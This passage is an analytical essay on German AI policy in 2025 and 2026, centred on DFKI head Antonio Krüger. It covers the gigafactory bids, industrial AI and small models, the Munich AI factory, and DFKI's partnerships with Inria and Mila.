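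The government has not followed the proposals on organisation. The roadmap divides responsibility among several ministries and the states, and assigns the frontier laboratories to SPRIND, the existing federal agency for disruptive innovation. The proposed AI agency is not due until the end of 2027, so the government could still create it, but the roadmap's milestones do not mention one. Fox and colleagues thought that a country with the highest ambitions would need a task force of ministers under the head of the chancellery, and that a division within one ministry would be enough for a country with the lowest. The German arrangement lies somewhere between the two, although the government's stated aim is close to the highest level of ambition.

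The gigafactory bid is an example of what the white paper was meant to prevent. Leading German companies had tried to agree on a joint application, but the talks failed before the paper appeared. Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group, Ionos with the construction company Hochtief, the state of Bavaria, the start-up Lyceum and a Saxon consortium then registered their interest separately. Lyceum planned to build in Denmark, where energy is cheaper and permits come faster.

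Binnig and colleagues wanted everyone to support the research centre in Jülich instead, and complained that some politicians and companies treated the choice of site as regional development policy. Jülich already runs JUPITER, a supercomputer with about 24,000 AI processors, and has experience and a reliable power supply. These are good reasons to support Jülich, but Lippert had led the Jülich Supercomputing Centre for many years, and the paper gives only his university in Frankfurt as his affiliation.

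The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026, according to n-tv's *EU startet Milliarden-Projekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Almost ten billion euros in funding was available, and the bidders included Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Divided equally among seven sites, the funding comes to about 1.4 billion euros each. If a gigafactory costs around four billion euros to build, that fits the earlier EU plan to cover up to 35% of construction costs, with investors paying the rest and all operating costs. If construction costs six to eight billion euros, another estimate in the KIRA report, the public share falls to roughly 18 to 24%.

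A German winner would achieve much of what the authors wanted even without a national partnership. The government plans to start operating a gigafactory in early 2028, somewhat sooner than the authors had asked. Krüger does not seem to have insisted on Jülich. He attended the opening of Telekom's AI Factory in Munich and called it very good news for research, Germany and Europe, according to DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany*. Telekom had described the computing centre it was planning with Nvidia as a first step towards a gigafactory.

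### How far Krüger had moved

The white paper differs from Krüger's 2021 statements in several places, though less than it first appears. He signed its call for a CERN for AI, which he had doubted that Europe needed. But the white paper uses the term for a network of research centres with access to large computers, which resembles the alliance of top institutions he had wanted all along.

His support for Jülich departs more clearly from his warning against leaving AI to the high-performance computing community. The proposed AI council might have given AI specialists control, but the computing centre would still have run the machines.

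His 2025 statements on regulation are hard to reconcile. At GITEX Europe he praised European rules as an advantage, as he had in 2021, while the white paper expresses serious doubt that they help European companies in the world market. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a sentence by his co-authors that he would not have written himself.

Krüger's position shifted most on frontier models. Less than two years after his plea for "All of AI", he signed a text that warns Germany against settling for "niche technologies" (translated), such as adapting other countries' models to particular fields. This is closer to Kersting's call to rebuild GPT-3 than to anything Krüger had said on his own. But when he spoke alone at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin, he named small language models as a priority for Europe, according to DFKI's *Europe's best chance for AI leadership*.

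## 2026: industrial AI, smaller models and partnerships with France and Canada

In 2026 Krüger mostly argued for industrial AI. He told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) in February that it lets Germany "play to its strengths", by which he meant smaller, specialised models that use more than a decade of data from the Mittelstand. He thinks this gives Germany a chance to catch up without the huge investments that the United States and China are making, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). In April he said in *AI as a Transformer* (2026), a DFKI press release for the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair, that companies not yet using AI to improve products and processes should start now or risk falling behind.

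The argument depends on four assumptions: German companies have the production data, the data are good, the companies will let others work with the data, and general models from abroad cannot do the same job as well or as cheaply.

### Production data and trade secrets

Leading politicians also believe the data exist. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the World Economic Forum in January that Germany had one of the world's largest pools of industrial data. Economics Minister Katherina Reiche said in August that Germany and Europe were among the strongest players in data from complex production processes, according to dpa's *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). Neither they nor Krüger gave a figure. The claim is plausible for a country with so many specialised manufacturers, but manufacturers do not necessarily keep their machines' sensor data in a form suitable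 for training.

In Hannover Messe's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), Krüger also considers the historical quality of the data excellent and expects it to give Germany a certain advantage over the United States. The article mentions no such advantage over China, whose factories also collect production data. China is also the more dangerous competitor for German manufacturers. German exports to China fell to 81.8 billion euros in 2025, the lowest in a decade, and DW reports that car deliveries have dropped by 66% since 2022.

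Sharing the data is harder, and Krüger treated it as an open question when he told Deutsche Welle that Germany would benefit from building an infrastructure "trustworthy enough for companies to hand over their data". Production data often contain trade secrets, and Hannover Messe acknowledges that some companies hesitate to use AI for fear of revealing them. This secrecy keeps the data from American AI companies, which is part of Germany's supposed advantage, but it also stops German machine builders from pooling their data.

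A large manufacturer can get around this by training on its own data. Bosch, for example, is spending about 2.4 billion euros on AI for manufacturing, mainly to improve quality control. A company with 200 employees may not have enough data and would then have to pool it with other companies, possibly competitors. Krüger's argument is therefore more convincing for Bosch than for the Mittelstand companies he talks about.

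### How many manufacturers use AI

Nearly two-thirds of German industrial companies use AI in production, according to a survey by the network equipment maker Cisco. Hannover Messe cites the survey as proof that Germany has a leading position in Europe. Cisco questioned more than 1,000 executives in 19 countries, but only about 100 were in Germany. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and executives who answer a survey for a trade fair probably do not represent small manufacturers well.

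The government's expert commission had found that only 10% of manufacturing companies used AI in 2023. Use has almost certainly grown since then, but the two surveys are too different to show by how much.

Companies that have started using AI do not always make much progress with it. Ishansh Gupta, who leads BMW's work on AI and digitalisation, told DW that German firms often try to perfect their AI products before introducing them, while American and Chinese firms release imperfect versions and learn from users. Krüger thinks the biggest shortcoming is how slowly Germany is developing its infrastructure and the network of companies and institutions around it. Both may be right, but more computing power would do little for a company that holds back its product until it is perfect.

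### What general models can do in a factory

Hannover Messe also claims that language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude matter less on the factory floor than people had hoped. "Physical AI", meaning robots and production systems that control themselves, is supposed to matter more. The article's reason, which fits Krüger's case, is that language models learn from public data and not from what happens inside a particular factory.

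Some of the article's own examples suggest the opposite. Siemens is using an AI agent that plans and carries out complex engineering tasks. The industry association VDMA and the consulting firm Strategy& estimate that generative AI could raise profit margins in mechanical and plant engineering by up to 10.7 percentage points. Much of a manufacturer's work is in design, planning, purchasing and customer service, where a general model can help without sensor data.

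General models may also become useful for machines. In October, idw's *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026) announced a German discussion paper that presents large AI models as a chance to get different robots to work together. The paper proposes this without demonstrating it, but it weakens the assumption that factories need only small models.

### Transfer in practice

The November 2025 issue of DFKI's magazine, *AI as a Transformer*, describes a project with Stahl Holding Saar, a steel group in Saarland. The company wants to sort scrap so that it can use more of it to make new steel, and had been using a large image-recognition model to do this. Researchers led by Wolfgang Maaß made the model more compact. The smaller version uses less energy and in some cases performs better.

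The work belongs to ESCADE, a project of DFKI and Saarland University to cut the energy use of AI. Its researchers shrink models in two ways. Knowledge distillation transfers only the knowledge required for a task from a large "teacher" model to a small "student" model. Neural architecture search uses an AI system, instead of human experts, to look for the network design that best suits the task. DFKI says each method can make models up to 90% smaller. It gives no accuracy or cost figures for the steel group, so it is hard to tell how much the company gained.

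The example supports the case for small models, but it does not show that general models cannot do industrial work. The large model was already sorting scrap, and the small one mainly did it more efficiently. German companies can save money by using small models, but somebody still has to build the large models from which they are distilled.

The magazine also describes TransferLabs, in which DFKI works closely with one partner. The partner's employees join DFKI's research teams to develop and test prototypes in a protected data room. This partly addresses the secrecy problem, since the partner can see what happens to its data. In a joint interview with Krüger, Andreas Dengel, who runs DFKI's Kaiserslautern site, named labs for observing cell cultures, modernising forensics and improving security in finance. He thought successful transfer required joint projects and visible successes.

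Krüger spoke more generally about connecting research with business and mentioned more than 400 projects with partners. He added that research only has an impact once it becomes part of society. But the count is weak evidence of results, because a project can end with a prototype that nobody uses. Most of the industrial partners that the magazine names, among them BASF, John Deere, Munich Re and Stahl Holding Saar, are large companies. These examples do not show that small manufacturers can benefit in the same way, though DFKI may do more for the Mittelstand than they suggest.

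### The Munich AI factory

Deutsche Telekom opened its AI factory in Munich, also called the Industrial AI Cloud, on 5 February 2026. Telekom and Nvidia had announced it the previous November as a one-billion-euro project. It has nearly 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. Telekom converted an existing building and finished in six months, instead of the usual 12 to 24. Later in February, the company said customers were already using more than a third of the capacity. According to DW, the first customers included Agile Robots, a Munich robotics company, and PhysicsX, which specialises in technical simulation.

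Telekom claims that all 450 million people in the EU could use an AI assistant at the same time on these computers. That would be about 45,000 people per processor, so the claim can only be true for small models and light use. The factory has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 processors, by the conversion rate in the KIRA report on German data centres. That is just under 3% of what the report's least ambitious strategy requires by the end of 2028. The factory has about a tenth as many processors as an AI gigafactory, which is a lot for specialised models but not much for training frontier models.

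Krüger discussed the factory on Telekom's own podcast. According to DFKI, he said that the aim of sovereignty in a globalised world is to have a choice and avoid depending on individual partners, not to be completely autonomous. He therefore thought it made sense to offer companies alternatives under European law, since they consider their data valuable and want to keep it safe.

This is a sensible definition, because no European country could produce every part of an AI system itself. But the factory only partly meets his standard. Customers get another cloud provider and a European legal framework, but still depend on Nvidia for the processors. A second factory with the same chips would add capacity but leave customers just as dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia and Telekom are both DFKI shareholders.

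### The Rise of AI keynote

Krüger combined these points in his opening speech at the tenth Rise of AI conference in Berlin. He gave it in the first half of 2026, judging by its position in the news list on DFKI's page about him. He named talent, infrastructure and industrial data as the three assets behind a European "AI lift-off moment". He thought the industrial data, which leading industries had built up over more than 15 years, would be critical for the next generation of physical AI.

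Krüger wanted Europe to expand infrastructure at every level of the technology, keep welcoming foreign researchers, and get much better at turning research into products. The areas he named for such products were trusted AI, small language models and "Twinned AI", which evidently refers to digital twins, the data-driven copies of machines or factories. All three are subjects that DFKI works on or Krüger regularly comments on. According to DFKI, he thought that Germany and France should lead Europe's approach to AI and that Europe should work more closely with Canada on reliable systems.

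His claim about talent is the weakest part of the speech. He said that Europe was becoming more attractive to AI researchers from abroad, but DFKI's account gives no figures. Government and OECD findings from 2020 and 2023 suggested the opposite for Germany. They are too old to rule out a change in 2025 or 2026, but Krüger needs newer evidence to counter them. Preferably, it would show how many researchers moved and where they went, because Germany would gain little directly if they chose Paris or Zurich.

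### Agreements with Inria and Mila

DFKI had worked with the French computer science institute Inria for decades, at first mainly between Saarbrücken and Nancy, according to DFKI's *German and French AI competence centres strengthen European AI sovereignty*. The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on 22 January 2020, the first anniversary of the Aachen Treaty (DFKI 2020). Mixed teams from both have since run research projects (DFKI, *Working Together for Applied AI*). So some cooperation already existed in 2021, when Krüger complained that the two governments had achieved very little together.

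On 18 June 2026 the institutes agreed to found a French-German Center on AI. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes what they plan:

- a "Project Factory" that turns joint research into prototypes and software, with direct access for companies and room for other research institutes;
- exchanges of researchers, career paths across both countries and joint summer schools;
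- a think tank that advises politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and standards.

The partners planned to open offices from July and start the first programmes in late 2026. Krüger said they were moving "beyond mere declarations of intent". The agreement is more specific than a general promise to cooperate, and both countries' research ministers attended the signing. But the announcement gives no budget, number of jobs or minimum contribution from either side, so outsiders cannot tell how large the centre will be.

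In September 2025, the German and French research ministries had already named Inria and DFKI among the key actors in a joint roadmap (BMFTR and MESR, 2025). A Franco-German report on AI for industry followed in April 2026. According to IMT (2026), its proposals were intended to feed into an Important Project of Common European Interest, a scheme under which EU countries can jointly subsidise industry. Such a project could bring substantial funding, though not necessarily to the new centre.

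In February 2026 the German and Canadian governments founded the Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce strategic dependence on other countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September DFKI and Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, announced a partnership at the city's ALL IN conference. DFKI describes it as part of the two countries' closer cooperation but names no sum or specific duties for either institute. Mila reached a separate agreement with Inria in October (Mila, 2026), so each of the three institutes now has an agreement with the other two.

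At ALL IN, Germany and Canada promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, an organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI (LawZero (2026)). Bengio also founded Mila and chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which Krüger contributes. The funding matches Krüger's call to work with Canada on reliable AI, but it is not for joint work between DFKI and Mila and does not show what they will do together.

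### Small models or frontier models?

Reiche said in August that Germany "probably won't win the race" in large language models but was very well positioned in industrial AI. Her government's roadmap, published three months earlier, nevertheless aims for at least three frontier laboratories in Europe by 2028.

In January Krüger had sat on a more optimistic panel, *Next Frontier AI*, at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. The other speakers came from Siemens, the consultancy McKinsey, the investor Acton Capital, the innovation agency SPRIND and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image-generating models. According to DLD's summary, the panel's central message was that Europe had not lost the AI race and was picking up speed. The summary does not attribute this message to any one speaker, so it is not evidence of Krüger's own view. Reiche and the panel can both be right, because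 she was talking about German language models and the panel was discussing European AI as a whole.

Krüger's position is harder to determine because the September 2025 white paper warned Germany against settling for niche technologies, but a few months later he recommended small, specialised models as Germany's strength.

The two positions can be reconciled. The white paper's frontier models included models for robots, and Krüger expects industrial data to be critical for physical AI. A large European model for robots could use those data, and researchers could then distil it into small models for individual factories. Companies would have useful products now, while Germany and its partners worked on the larger model until 2030. Both plans also need more computing power in Europe, which Krüger has supported throughout.

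Industrial AI and a frontier model compete for money and priority. Industrial AI appeals to Krüger partly because Germany would not have to match American and Chinese spending, whereas a frontier model would require far more than Germany has managed to spend so far. That expense is harder to justify if small models are enough to keep German industry competitive. If they are not, Germany will still have to pay for the large models that the white paper demanded. It is unclear from Krüger's statements in 2026 how he would divide a limited budget between the two.

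A German-Canadian company may offer a compromise. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg signed a merger agreement in September to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The merger is subject to regulatory approval. If the company succeeds, German customers will have another supplier to choose from, which is what Krüger means by sovereignty, but the merger would not produce the German frontier model that the white paper called for.

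If Krüger's own forecast for the economy is right, relying on industrial AI alone is risky. He told DW that manufacturing would still play a big role over the next five to ten years but would no longer be the most important sector, and that Germany had to move gradually towards services, especially digital ones. Production data are much less useful for services, so a country making that shift has more reason to develop general models, or at least to secure reliable access to them.
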